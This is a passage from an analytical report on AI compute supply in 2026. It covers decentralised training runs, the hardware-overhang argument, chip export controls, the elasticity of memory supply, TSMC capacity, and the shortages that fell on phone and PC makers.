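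Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a much shorter test of a larger model, in which 48 A100s in five data centres trained a model with 100 billion weights for about two days, until the team stopped because of the cost. According to *What is Agora?*, Pluralis followed its 8-billion-weight model in September 2026 with a 13-billion-weight model, trained on 62.4 billion tokens as a systems test. The table compares these runs with xAI's Grok 4, for which Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any known training run. Avraham and colleagues measured the operations for Pluralis-8B, and the other figures come from the formula for training compute.

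| Run | Main hardware | Tokens | Operations | Times less than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Data-centre GPUs | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | Game and workstation cards | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 |
| Pluralis-13B | Mixed | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 100,000 |
| Orion-100B | Data-centre GPUs | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |

The newest frontier models may have used more compute than Grok 4, which would widen the gap. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted this would happen because organisers would struggle to gather enough machines. The later Pluralis and Orion runs were all smaller than Covenant-72B, which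 is consistent with that doubt.

Home computers are better suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Generating these attempts often takes more than 90 per cent of the training time, and the machines that do it rarely need to communicate. Pluralis has used Macs to generate attempts and a data-centre GPU to update the model's weights.

### Could better algorithms make ordinary hardware enough?

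Writers on AI risk use the term "hardware overhang" for a world that already has far more computing power than the best possible algorithms would need. If someone found a way to train powerful AI with a small fraction of today's compute, the method could spread in days, and people could use it on machines they already owned without waiting years for new chip factories. Limits on the sale of new chips would then come too late.

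Consumer hardware already has enough raw computing power to repeat Grok 4's training. Doing so in 100 days, at 30 per cent of peak speed, would take about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 460,000 RTX 5090s. That is a little over 1 per cent of the lower estimate of what gamers owned at the end of 2025, or about 8 per cent after the sixfold loss from spreading the work across 10,000 sites. A better algorithm would therefore help most by letting scattered machines with little memory work together, rather than by reducing the amount of arithmetic.

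Persuading owners to take part is another obstacle. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates proteins. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network of that size would need a 25-fold improvement in algorithms to match Grok 4, and one with only as much compute as Pluralis-8B used would need a 16,000-fold improvement. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year, the larger network would match Grok 4 in about three years and the smaller one in about nine, though a single breakthrough could shorten the wait.

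Training looks much further off for one person with one card. An RTX 5090 running all year at 30 per cent of its peak does about 4 × 10²¹ operations, so it would need about a 125,000-fold improvement.

Running a powerful model at home is much more plausible. A company with AI chips could train the model and release its weights, and anyone with a suitable card could use them the same day. The card's memory limits the model to about 60 billion weights on an RTX 5090 and far fewer on most other cards. If developers fit much more ability into models of that size, millions of existing machines would become more capable without any new chips. The overhang argument is therefore stronger for using AI than for training it, which would still depend on someone with AI chips.

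A better algorithm would also work in data centres, whose owners have more computing power and far better memory and connections between chips. They would probably get further with it than any group of gamers, which makes it less likely that an unknown group would overtake the leading companies. But if some level of AI ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, the leading companies' advantage doesn't remove the danger.

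AI chips outside the leading companies are a more usable overhang than game cards, because many already have large memories and fast links. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. That leaves at least 8 million H100-equivalents outside these labs, about as much as the lower estimate for all game cards.

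### Where to draw the line between game cards and AI chips

Governments that want to track or restrict AI development find it convenient to do so through chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large, centralised sites are easy to detect and belong to few organisations. Gaming cards make tracking and restriction harder because a top card processes 8-bit numbers at between a fifth and two-fifths of an H100's speed. A limit on arithmetic speed strict enough to cover data-centre chips somewhat weaker than the H100 will also cover cards that people buy for games.

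Regulators could test for memory speed or fast links instead, which separate the products more clearly. But a rule based on links would miss firms that manage with slow ones. Regulators could also exempt chips that makers sell for games, although buyers could still put those in servers. Or they could regulate large collections of chips and ignore single ones. An owner would need at least 230 RTX 5090s to reach a hypothetical limit of 100 H100-equivalents, so the rule wouldn't affect gamers. It probably wouldn't cover a project like Pluralis-8B either, because no contributor owns that many. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit how small a model regulators can control through rules on data centres.

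The United States has tried several of these tests in its rules for China. Its October 2022 controls covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Gaming cards lack those links, so they remained legal to export. Nvidia then sold China data-centre chips with slower links, and in October 2023 the government dropped link speed from the test.

The new limit used total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed an export licence for China, even if its maker sold it for games. Weaker chips could need one only if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. The RTX 4090 does up to 661 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 5,300, so the rule covered it.

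Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a cut-down card for China (TweakTown, *US government is adjusting export regulations for China*). It later made a similar version of the RTX 5090, whose TPP is about 6,700. In April 2025 the government extended its controls to Nvidia's H20, a data-centre chip with modest arithmetic but fast memory. Later that year Nvidia released a second version of the RTX 5090 for China, the 5090D V2, with slower memory and 24 gigabytes instead of 32.

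In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider exports of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security requirements. Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026) gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The full RTX 5090 is well below both. But the change doesn't remove the need for a licence, and the chips it names are all for data centres. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that the government has also scrapped the worldwide licence requirements of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion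 framework, although they remain in the text of the regulations.

On 15 May 2026, China added the RTX 5090D V2 to its list of banned imports, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). Nvidia had weakened that card to meet American limits.

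## How quickly does chip supply respond when demand jumps?

A government can change within weeks which countries may buy a chip, but increasing chip production takes months at some stages and years at others. If demand exceeds capacity in the meantime, buyers bid against one another and prices rise much more than output, as happened with memory chips in 2026.

### How much more memory did higher prices bring?

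Economists measure the response with supply elasticity, the percentage change in quantity supplied for a 1 per cent change in price. At an elasticity of 1, a 10 per cent price rise brings about 10 per cent more supply. At 0.1, it brings about 1 per cent more. For large changes the formula is

elasticity = ln(Q₁ ÷ Q₀) ÷ ln(P₁ ÷ P₀),

where Q₀ and P₀ are the quantity and average price at the start, and Q₁ and P₁ are those at the end. The logarithms treat one large rise as many small ones in a row. A price that quadruples, for instance, has gone up by 1 per cent about 139 times.

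The market research firm Counterpoint Research estimates that DRAM revenue was 369 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at just under $200 billion, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. It also estimates that the number of bits shipped grew by about 4 per cent. If both figures covered the whole year, as 조 assumes in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성*, the average price would have risen 4.5-fold and the elasticity would be about 0.03.

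That is probably too low, because the two figures cover different periods. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) gives the 4 per cent as growth on the previous quarter, and Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026) also describes it as growth during the quarter. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports a TrendForce estimate that revenue rose by 24.5 per cent on the previous quarter. Using these two quarterly figures, the average price rose by about 20 per cent, and the elasticity was about 0.2.

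The closest output figure for the whole year is a January forecast by Counterpoint Research (2026) that DRAM production would grow by 24 per cent in 2026. Revenue was 4.69 times as high as in 2025, so if production grew as forecast, the average price rose about 3.8-fold. The ratio of the log changes in output and price gives a supply elasticity of 0.16, meaning that output rose by about 0.16 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price.

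Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, allows a cleaner comparison because Counterpoint Research gives both figures for both periods (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球 NAND 闪存营收环比增 23% 创新高*, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Quantity | Revenue | Average price | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, on the previous quarter | +4% | +24.5% | +20% | 0.2 |
| DRAM, on the previous year | +24% (forecast output) | +369% | 3.8-fold | 0.16 |
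| Flash, on the previous quarter | +6% | +23% | +16% | 0.4 |
| Flash, on the previous year | +14% | about +500% | 5.3-fold | 0.08 |

The yearly elasticities are lower than the quarterly ones, although supply normally responds more over a year because producers have longer to adjust. This is probably because most of the memory shipped in any quarter comes from investments made years before, so output grows at a pace set by those investments, regardless of current prices. Prices rose sharply in the first half of 2026 and were rising more slowly by the third quarter.

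Even an elasticity of 0.16 probably overstates the response, because some of the 24 per cent growth in output would have happened without any price rise. Memory makers increase output in most years by fitting more bits onto each wafer. If output would have grown by 15 per cent anyway, the elasticity was only about 0.06. Makers had also been selling from stock a year earlier. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) found that those stocks were almost gone by late 2025, so shipments probably grew more slowly than production after that.

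The average DRAM price understates the price rise because it includes sales under older contracts. Buyers agree on HBM prices well in advance, and these rose less than ordinary DRAM prices in 2026. TrendForce also estimates that price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy. The average price was $1.90 a gigabit, but the contract price of a common 16-gigabit chip reached $48 in September, or $3 a gigabit. The elasticity would be even lower if it were measured using the price of extra memory bought outside older agreements.

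HBM has the opposite effect, because growth in bits understates growth in manufacturing capacity. Suppose a maker starts with 100 wafers, 10 of them for HBM, and an ordinary wafer holds three times as many bits as an HBM wafer. If it adds 10 more HBM wafers, its wafer output grows by 10 per cent but its bit output grows by less than 4 per cent. Chiam and colleagues give figures implying that HBM makes up about 9 per cent of the bits customers want in 2026, which takes about 22 per cent of the wafers if HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit. They expect that ratio to approach four with HBM4, which reached customers in volume in 2026, and to rise further with the next generation.

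Low elasticity on both sides of the market makes prices jump. Suppose that demand at the old price doubles, and that buyers cut their purchases by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price. The price then rises by a factor of

2^(1 ÷ (supply elasticity + 0.3)).

This example assumes that demand doubles at every price and that the price elasticity of demand is −0.3, both invented figures. With a supply elasticity of 0.16, the price rises to 4.5 times its original level and output grows by about 27 per cent. With a supply elasticity of 1, the price rises to only 1.7 times its original level and output grows by 70 per cent. The result for 0.16 is close to what happened to DRAM.

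### Packaging, wafers and memory grow at different speeds

Advanced packaging has expanded fastest. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that TSMC could package 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The midpoints of these ranges imply almost fivefold growth in two years, or about 2.2-fold a year.

Packaging is easier to expand because its wiring is much coarser than the circuits on a processor. It doesn't need extreme ultraviolet machines, and more companies can do it. TSMC has passed some CoWoS work to specialist packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor. Some Google and Amazon chips use EMIB, Intel's competing method. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered CoWoS supply tight but easing. They thought TSMC was now planning its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it could make, since any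 packaging lines beyond that would sit idle.

Extra packaging capacity increases chip shipments sooner than extra capacity to make processors. Epoch AI estimates that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before an AI chip ships, and processor manufacturing about 16 weeks before.

Making more processor wafers requires cleanroom space, either in a new building or free in an old one. Cleanrooms are large halls with carefully filtered air. When TSMC builds a new one, it must then install and test several kinds of machine before it can increase production. Chiam and colleagues identify cleanroom space as the main limit on N3 and expected TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told analysts in October 2026 that machines were also in short supply, according to the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

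TSMC has four N3 factories on the way:

| N3 factory | Stage in October 2026 | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | On schedule | 2028 |

TSMC's additional Tainan factory is due to start 15 to 20 months after the announcement. That is fast for a leading-edge plant, and the company is building on a site where it already has other plants. Even in Arizona, where the building is finished, installing machines and preparing for production will take most of a year.

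TSMC can get some extra N3 wafers sooner, and is doing so by converting N5 machines to N3, sending some manufacturing steps to other factories and getting more wafers out of its existing machines. SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2025 works out at about 128,000 N3 wafers a month. TechNode reports a capacity of 160,000–175,000 a month in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce expected 180,000 by early in the fourth. If these figures are comparable, N3 output grew by around 40 per cent in less than a year. But a machine moved from N5 no longer makes N5 wafers, so the total supply of advanced wafers grew by less.

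Memory supply responds most slowly. Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028, or about 22 per cent a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. Most of the large new factories open in 2028. Micron raised its spending plans in autumn 2026, mostly for construction. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said this would mainly help to provide cleanroom space "in late calendar 2028 and beyond", according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). A new factory then needs several more quarters to reach high output, according to 聯合新聞網's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺* (2026). A decision made in 2026 may therefore add little memory before 2029.

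Some projects started earlier will add supply before then. According to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026), SK Hynix plans to have its M15X factory running at full capacity by the end of 2026, and expected its DRAM shipments to grow by about 25 per cent in the fourth quarter. Micron expects sizeable shipments from its Tongluo site in Taiwan from the middle of 2027.

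In the past, memory makers could also raise output without new buildings by shrinking their circuits. Micron says each new process now adds fewer bits per wafer than earlier ones did. SK Hynix told analysts that more investment and more factories do not necessarily mean more supply, because HBM takes a growing share of its resources (董, in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026)). Both companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because those customers are more willing to sign contracts at high prices. But the amount of wafer capacity HBM uses is independent evidence that part of their explanation is true.

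Supply should respond more over several years than it did in 2026. If output grows by 24 per cent in 2026 and by another 50 per cent by 2028, it will reach 1.86 times its 2025 level. With a 3.8-fold price rise, that gives an elasticity of nearly 0.5, about three times the one-year figure. This assumes that bits grow in line with capacity and that prices stay at their level in the third quarter of 2026.

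Buyers can adapt much faster than factories. Some SK Hynix customers have asked for HBM stacks with 8 layers of memory instead of 12. The same number of layers then makes 50% more stacks, which supplies more AI chips with less memory each. SK Hynix described this as a way for customers to build more systems from a limited supply.

### Why did suppliers build so little before the shortage?

The surge in AI construction began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. Chiam and colleagues conclude that TSMC was unprepared for the demand for N3.

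Part of the explanation is that TSMC did not usually add capacity to a node once it had reached its target, as its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026. This made sense when phone makers were the main customers. They moved to the next node every few years and freed capacity on the old one for other customers, so a factory built late in a node's life might have stood half empty. AI chip designers upset this pattern by moving to N3 together in 2026, before phone makers had left it.

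TSMC also remains cautious about its other customers. Wei said high component prices and economic uncertainty were still hurting consumer markets, so the company was planning prudently for 2027. A foundry that built enough capacity for both AI and a full recovery in phone demand could have too much if either fell short.

Memory makers had stronger reasons for caution, because they sell a largely standard product and have repeatedly built too much of it. Server memory sold for about $1 a gigabit at the peak of the previous boom in 2018, and DRAM sold for 20 to 30 cents a gigabit before the current boom. That is a fall of 70 to 80 per cent, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same products. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will generate roughly $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, about 65 per cent more than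 in the whole previous decade. This implies that their combined free cash flow from DRAM averaged only about $18 billion a year over that decade.

A memory factory costs almost as much to own when it is partly idle as when it is full. According to SemiAnalysis, memory makers use about 95 per cent of their capacity in a boom and far less in a slump. Suppose a factory can process 1 million wafers a year, has fixed costs of $4 billion a year and spends a further $2,000 on each wafer. In a boom, it runs at 95 per cent of capacity, sells wafers for $7,000 each and makes a profit of $750 million a year. In a slump, it runs at 70 per cent, sells them for $5,000 each and loses $1.9 billion a year.

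Closing the factory would be worse, because each wafer still brings in $3,000 more than it costs to process. Every maker has the same reason to keep producing, so a glut can last a long time. Long construction times also make gluts more likely, because companies decide to build when prices are high and their factories all open two or three years later. A maker that remembers past gluts will wait for evidence that demand will last, and by then it is too late to prevent the shortage.

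Plaintiffs in lawsuits filed in 2026 offer a rival explanation, alleging that memory makers coordinated. The market is concentrated enough to make this plausible. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8 per cent of DRAM revenue, SK Hynix 28.7 per cent and Micron 20.6 per cent, a combined 87 per cent.

But a large maker can have good reason to hold back without speaking to its rivals, because extra output lowers the price of everything it sells. If it raises output by 1 per cent, its revenue changes by roughly

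1 − (its market share ÷ demand elasticity) per cent,

where demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price goes up by 1 per cent. If that is 0.3, as in the earlier example, Samsung's revenue would fall by about 0.26 per cent, even before the cost of making the extra chips. The Chinese maker CXMT, with 9 per cent of the market, would gain 0.7 per cent. If demand elasticity is 0.5, Samsung would gain too, but only about a quarter of a per cent.

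CXMT's share of revenue rose from 5 to 9 per cent in a year, while the combined share of the three leaders fell. That fits the theory that each large company limited output for its own reasons, but it also fits coordination, since companies outside a cartel gain when its members restrict output. Prices and market shares therefore can't show which explanation is right, and the plaintiffs would need evidence of an agreement between the companies.

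Coordination among memory makers also isn't needed to explain why extra supply is taking so long now. TSMC, which doesn't make DRAM, invested late and ran out of cleanroom space too. An agreement could have delayed the memory makers' decision to build, but it would not explain the roughly two years that construction then takes.

### What persuaded them to expand?

Memory customers used to rely on informal promises about future supply. They now sign binding contracts of up to five years, and suppliers ask them to pay 25 to 30 per cent of the cost in advance or to help finance new factories, according to Peter Lee, an analyst at Citi quoted by Hindustan Times. Even these terms may not secure priority. The fund manager Carl Kawaja recalled Elon Musk telling him that Musk had offered Samsung a long-term commitment and then financing guarantees for its factories, and that Samsung's chairman had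 replied each time that everyone else was offering the same.

By the end of October 2026, SK Hynix had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). The agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, set a price range and include deposits.

Micron has 26 such agreements and expects them to bring in more than 35 per cent of its revenue up to 2030. Customers have committed $32 billion in financial support, mostly as cash deposits. The agreements that specify how prices will be set are worth about $150 billion at the promised volumes and the lowest permitted prices.

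These terms move part of the risk of a glut to the customer. Suppose the memory factory's customers have agreed to buy half its capacity at $7,000 a wafer. When the slump comes, the factory still sells 500,000 wafers at that price and another 200,000 at $5,000. It loses $900 million instead of $1.9 billion. The customers pay $1 billion more than the market price in return for a secure supply during the shortage.

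Mehrotra said that the agreements gave Micron better knowledge of future demand, and that this supported its decision to spend more. Micron's capital spending was $27.4 billion in the financial year that ended in September 2026. It plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the next financial year and more in the second half. SK Hynix also plans to spend considerably more in 2027 than in 2026, partly on the first factory at its new site in Yongin.

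Nvidia has gone further than any other buyer. Its commitments to suppliers, which stood at $390 billion in October 2026, had been $279 billion in July and only $119 billion in April. Tom's Hardware gives the schedule:

| Nvidia's financial year | Commitments due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to late January 2027) | $69bn |
| 2028 (to late January 2028) | $203bn |
| 2029 (to late January 2029) | $92bn |
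| 2030 and later | $26bn |

About 70 per cent of Nvidia's total commitments is due by late January 2028, before most of the large new memory factories open. Most of these commitments therefore reserve output from factories that already exist or are nearly finished. They can increase Nvidia's share of the supply without increasing the supply much. The remaining $118 billion is more useful to a company deciding whether to build a new factory. Nvidia has also said it could give suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand.

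TSMC has budgeted a record $60–64 billion for capital spending in 2026. It expects to spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. It intends to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. TSMC has not set a budget for 2027, but analysts forecast $75 billion on average, and UBS expects $90 billion.

TSMC relies less on its customers' word than it once did. It discusses demand with the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips, and sends its own staff to check how American data centres are progressing and whether they will have enough electricity. Wei reported that the results so far were good. TSMC can learn from these checks whether a data centre will be ready for the chips, but not whether the AI services running there will earn enough to justify buying more.

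Long contracts may make future slumps milder, as TechInsights suggests. They may also weaken the link between price and supply, because a price ceiling protects the buyer during a shortage but reduces the maker's reward for producing more. Nobody yet knows whether customers would honour the contracts in a glut, when they could save money by breaking them. Deposits discourage this, but a customer that has paid 25 per cent in advance might still break its contract if prices fell by half.

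### How double ordering can exaggerate demand

Double ordering means asking for more chips than a company needs, either by placing the same order with several suppliers or by inflating an order because the company expects to receive only part of it. It is a sensible response to rationing, but it makes a shortage look worse than it is.

Suppose suppliers can make 100 units a month and customers need 110. If the suppliers fill the same fraction of every order, each customer receives 91 per cent of what it ordered. The next month, the customers order 121 units in the hope of receiving 110. The suppliers can now fill only 83 per cent, so the customers raise their orders to 133. Orders keep growing by 10 per cent a month. After seven increases they reach 214 units, more than twice what the suppliers can make, although the true shortage is still 10 units.

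If a new factory then raises capacity to 110 units, customers can get everything they need and cancel their extra orders. Orders fall by almost half, though nobody is using fewer chips. A supplier that had built capacity for 214 units would have about twice as much as it needed.

Stockpiling has a similar effect. A company that uses a steady 100 memory modules a quarter has to buy about 131 in the quarter when it raises its reserve from four weeks' supply to eight. Its purchases then return to 100, and they fall to about 69 if it later cuts the reserve back to four weeks within a single quarter.

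Some of the demand for memory is clearly precautionary. In *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026), TrendForce reports that server buyers are building up reserves so that a missing part doesn't stop assembly. After signing long-term agreements, North American cloud companies placed further orders for server memory modules, and these orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. The flash-drive maker Apacer has borrowed money so it can buy chips whenever they become available. It is unknown how much of the total demand is precautionary.

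SK Hynix says customers want more than twice as much memory as it can supply. It also says the amounts under negotiation reflect real purchasing plans and are very likely to become orders. But SK Hynix can't easily tell whether a customer has asked Samsung and Micron for the same memory. In the example above, a 10 per cent shortage led to orders for more than twice capacity, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to how much new capacity AI companies will use.

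Deposits make double ordering expensive. If a customer needs $1 billion of memory but signs prepaid contracts for that amount with each of two suppliers, it has to put down $500–600 million instead of $250–300 million, and could lose half of that if it cancels one contract. Prepaid contracts are therefore better evidence of demand than ordinary orders.

Deposits don't protect suppliers from customers who honestly overestimate their own demand. Suppose three AI companies each expect to win half of the same market and buy enough memory to serve that half. Even if they all pay deposits and none of them orders anything twice, together they will have bought 50 per cent more memory than the market needs.

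## What gives way when AI and consumer buyers want the same capacity?

Until new factories open, an AI company that wants more chips or memory than it has ordered mostly has to take them from other customers. In 2026 this mainly hurt makers and buyers of cheap phones, PCs and games hardware. In earlier shortages, when AI made up little of the demand, small AI users lost out alongside gamers.

### How capacity moves from one buyer to another

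Often the higher bidder gets the supply. A phone that sells for less than $100 and has 4 gigabytes of DRAM contains $61 worth of memory at the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026, up from roughly $16 a year earlier. Few people who buy such a phone would pay $45 more, and the maker earns too little on it to absorb the difference. For an AI company, the same price rise adds about $17,000 to the cost of the DRAM attached to each general-purpose processor in a Rubin rack. The company pays because each processor serves two GPUs, which cost much more than $17,000 and would sit idle without that memory.

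Suppliers also choose among customers who would pay the same price. Chiam and colleagues give several reasons why TSMC favours AI buyers when allocating N3 wafers. AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging, so they sell for more. AI orders have brought TSMC most of its growth, and the AI labs' commitments to buy computing power let it see demand several years ahead. Phone and PC sales were barely growing even before the shortage. Memory makers have similar priorities. Micron stopped selling directly to consumers in 2025, and a Samsung executive expected HBM to take nearly 30 per cent of total DRAM production in 2027, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

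Small customers can lose supply they have already ordered. W5 Technologies, an Arizona company that makes military communications equipment, ordered servers months ahead of a deadline. In late May 2026 the supplier told W5 that the servers were on their way. Days later it said it had given them to a "more important order", Hindustan Times reports. Memory suppliers also pulled out of agreements with Framework, a small PC maker, after its customers had placed orders.

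Consumer companies also give up capacity by cancelling orders. In March 2026, phone makers were still placing orders with suppliers expecting phone sales to grow slightly that year. By November the major Android brands had cut their production orders, and some contract phone manufacturers had reduced capacity, according to Counterpoint Research data in IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). A phone maker often cancels because AI buyers have already bid up the price of memory, which makes its phones too expensive to sell. Once it cancels, other buyers don't have to outbid it for the wafers.

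AI buyers don't always outcompete consumer buyers for memory. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), an analysis by a market research firm, explains that Apple and Samsung have the cash and long-term agreements to secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. In August 2026 IDC expected iPhone shipments to fall by only 1.3 per cent that year, and Android shipments by 24.3 per cent. Size and early contracts protect a buyer whatever it makes. The chief executive of Karma Automotive, a small luxury carmaker, flew to South Korea four times in six months to see a memory supplier and still struggled to get firm prices and delivery dates.

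### How many AI chips could phone wafers and memory make?

Phone makers planned to use about 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated how many AI chips TSMC could make if it gave some of these wafers to AI designers instead.

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Additional Rubin GPUs | Or additional seventh-generation TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
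| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The larger case implies only six or seven Rubin GPUs per wafer. Each Rubin contains two large pieces of silicon. Under the earlier assumptions about size and defects, a wafer would yield about 27 usable pieces, enough for 13 GPUs. The lower figure may allow for more defects, or for the other N3 chips a rack needs.

Phone makers would give up far more chips than AI designers would gain. On the same assumptions, 109,000 wafers would have made about 59 million phone processors. Each additional Rubin GPU therefore means about 84 fewer high-end phones.

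The GPUs would also need memory. Chiam and colleagues estimated how much DRAM would become available if people bought fewer phones, PCs and other consumer devices.

| Fall in consumer shipments | DRAM freed | Share of total DRAM demand in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 billion gigabytes | about 3% |
| 25% | 3.5 billion gigabytes | about 7% |
| 50% | 6.9 billion gigabytes | about 14% |

Consumer devices account for only about 28 per cent of DRAM demand, so even if people stopped buying them altogether, memory makers could not meet orders for twice what they can supply. Chiam and colleagues conclude that a 10 per cent fall in consumer demand would not noticeably ease the shortage. They also point out that a 25 per cent fall would free bits equal to nearly 80 per cent of the year's HBM demand. But HBM needs more wafer area per bit, so the freed wafers would make only about a quarter of the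 HBM that AI buyers want.

Three per cent of DRAM demand is still a lot compared with what 0.7 million GPUs need. Each Rubin GPU has about 300 gigabytes of HBM, which uses capacity that could make 900 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Two GPUs share a general-purpose processor, and each GPU's half of the processor's memory is another 768 gigabytes. The total is 1,668 gigabytes per GPU, or 1.2 billion gigabytes for all of them. If each gigabyte of HBM4 displaces four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, as expected, the total rises to 1.4 billion. A 10 per cent fall in consumer shipments would therefore free roughly enough memory capacity for the GPUs that a quarter of the phone wafers could make.

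Suppliers had already reallocated much of this memory before phone and PC shipments fell. Chiam and colleagues believed in March that memory makers had planned for consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15 per cent and had allocated their capacity accordingly. Shipments then fell by about that much, and only a deeper fall would have produced a surplus.

### Phones and PCs in 2026

IDC had to cut its forecasts for 2026 several times within months.

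| Date of IDC forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | PC shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | −2.4% |
| December 2025, pessimistic scenario | −5.2% | −8.9% |
| February and March 2026 | −12.9% | −11.3% |
| May and June 2026 | −13.9% | −11.3% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | – |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −13.9% |

In December, IDC forecast shipments of 1.09 billion phones and 255 million PCs for 2026. It expects shipments to fall further in 2027, to 953 million phones, the first year below a billion since 2012, and 227 million PCs, the fewest since 2005 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Counterpoint Research's phone forecast for 2026 is close to IDC's, but it expects phone shipments to fall by 6 per cent in 2027, about half of IDC's 12.6 per cent.

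IDC's 2026 phone forecast rose slightly after August, probably because some phone makers moved production forward from 2027. IDC noted in October that some had raised production plans because they expected parts to become scarcer in 2027. Between August and December, IDC raised its 2026 forecast by about 30 million phones and cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million.

IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) blames the decline on both memory and the war between the United States and Iran, which raised oil and transport costs. IDC had already cut its PC outlook by 9 percentage points before the conflict escalated, according to Ubrani and Reith (2026) in *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%*. It cut its phone outlook by 12 points in February and by only 1 more in May, when it first counted the war. Memory therefore explains most of the early revisions. Later revisions are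 harder to attribute, because processors and capacitors (small parts that steady the current in a circuit) also became more expensive and the wider economy weakened, as IT之家 reports.

Early buying distorts the PC figures. Shipments grew by 3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, then fell by 3.8 per cent in the second and 20.1 per cent in the third, to 62.7 million. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributes much of the third-quarter drop to sellers that had stocked up before prices rose. Purchases moved from one quarter of 2026 to another don't change the annual figure, but sellers had also started stocking up in late 2025, according to IDC (2026). If they bought 5 million PCs in 2025 that they would otherwise have bought in 2026, the underlying fall in 2026 was about 11 per cent rather than 14.

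Phone shipments fell by a record 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to 255.3 million. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts the rise in memory costs over the year at about 350 per cent. In late 2025, IDC put memory at 15 to 20 per cent of the component cost of a mid-range phone, so a rise of that size would add 53 to 70 per cent to the total. For an expensive phone, with a share of 10 to 15 per cent, it would add 35 to 53 per cent. Makers with older contracts paid less than this.

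Shipments of the cheapest phones have fallen most. In 2025, makers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) reports that shipments in this segment were almost 60 per cent lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In May, IDC forecast that shipments would fall by 23 per cent in the Middle East and Africa, where many people buy cheap phones, and by 6.3 per cent in North America.

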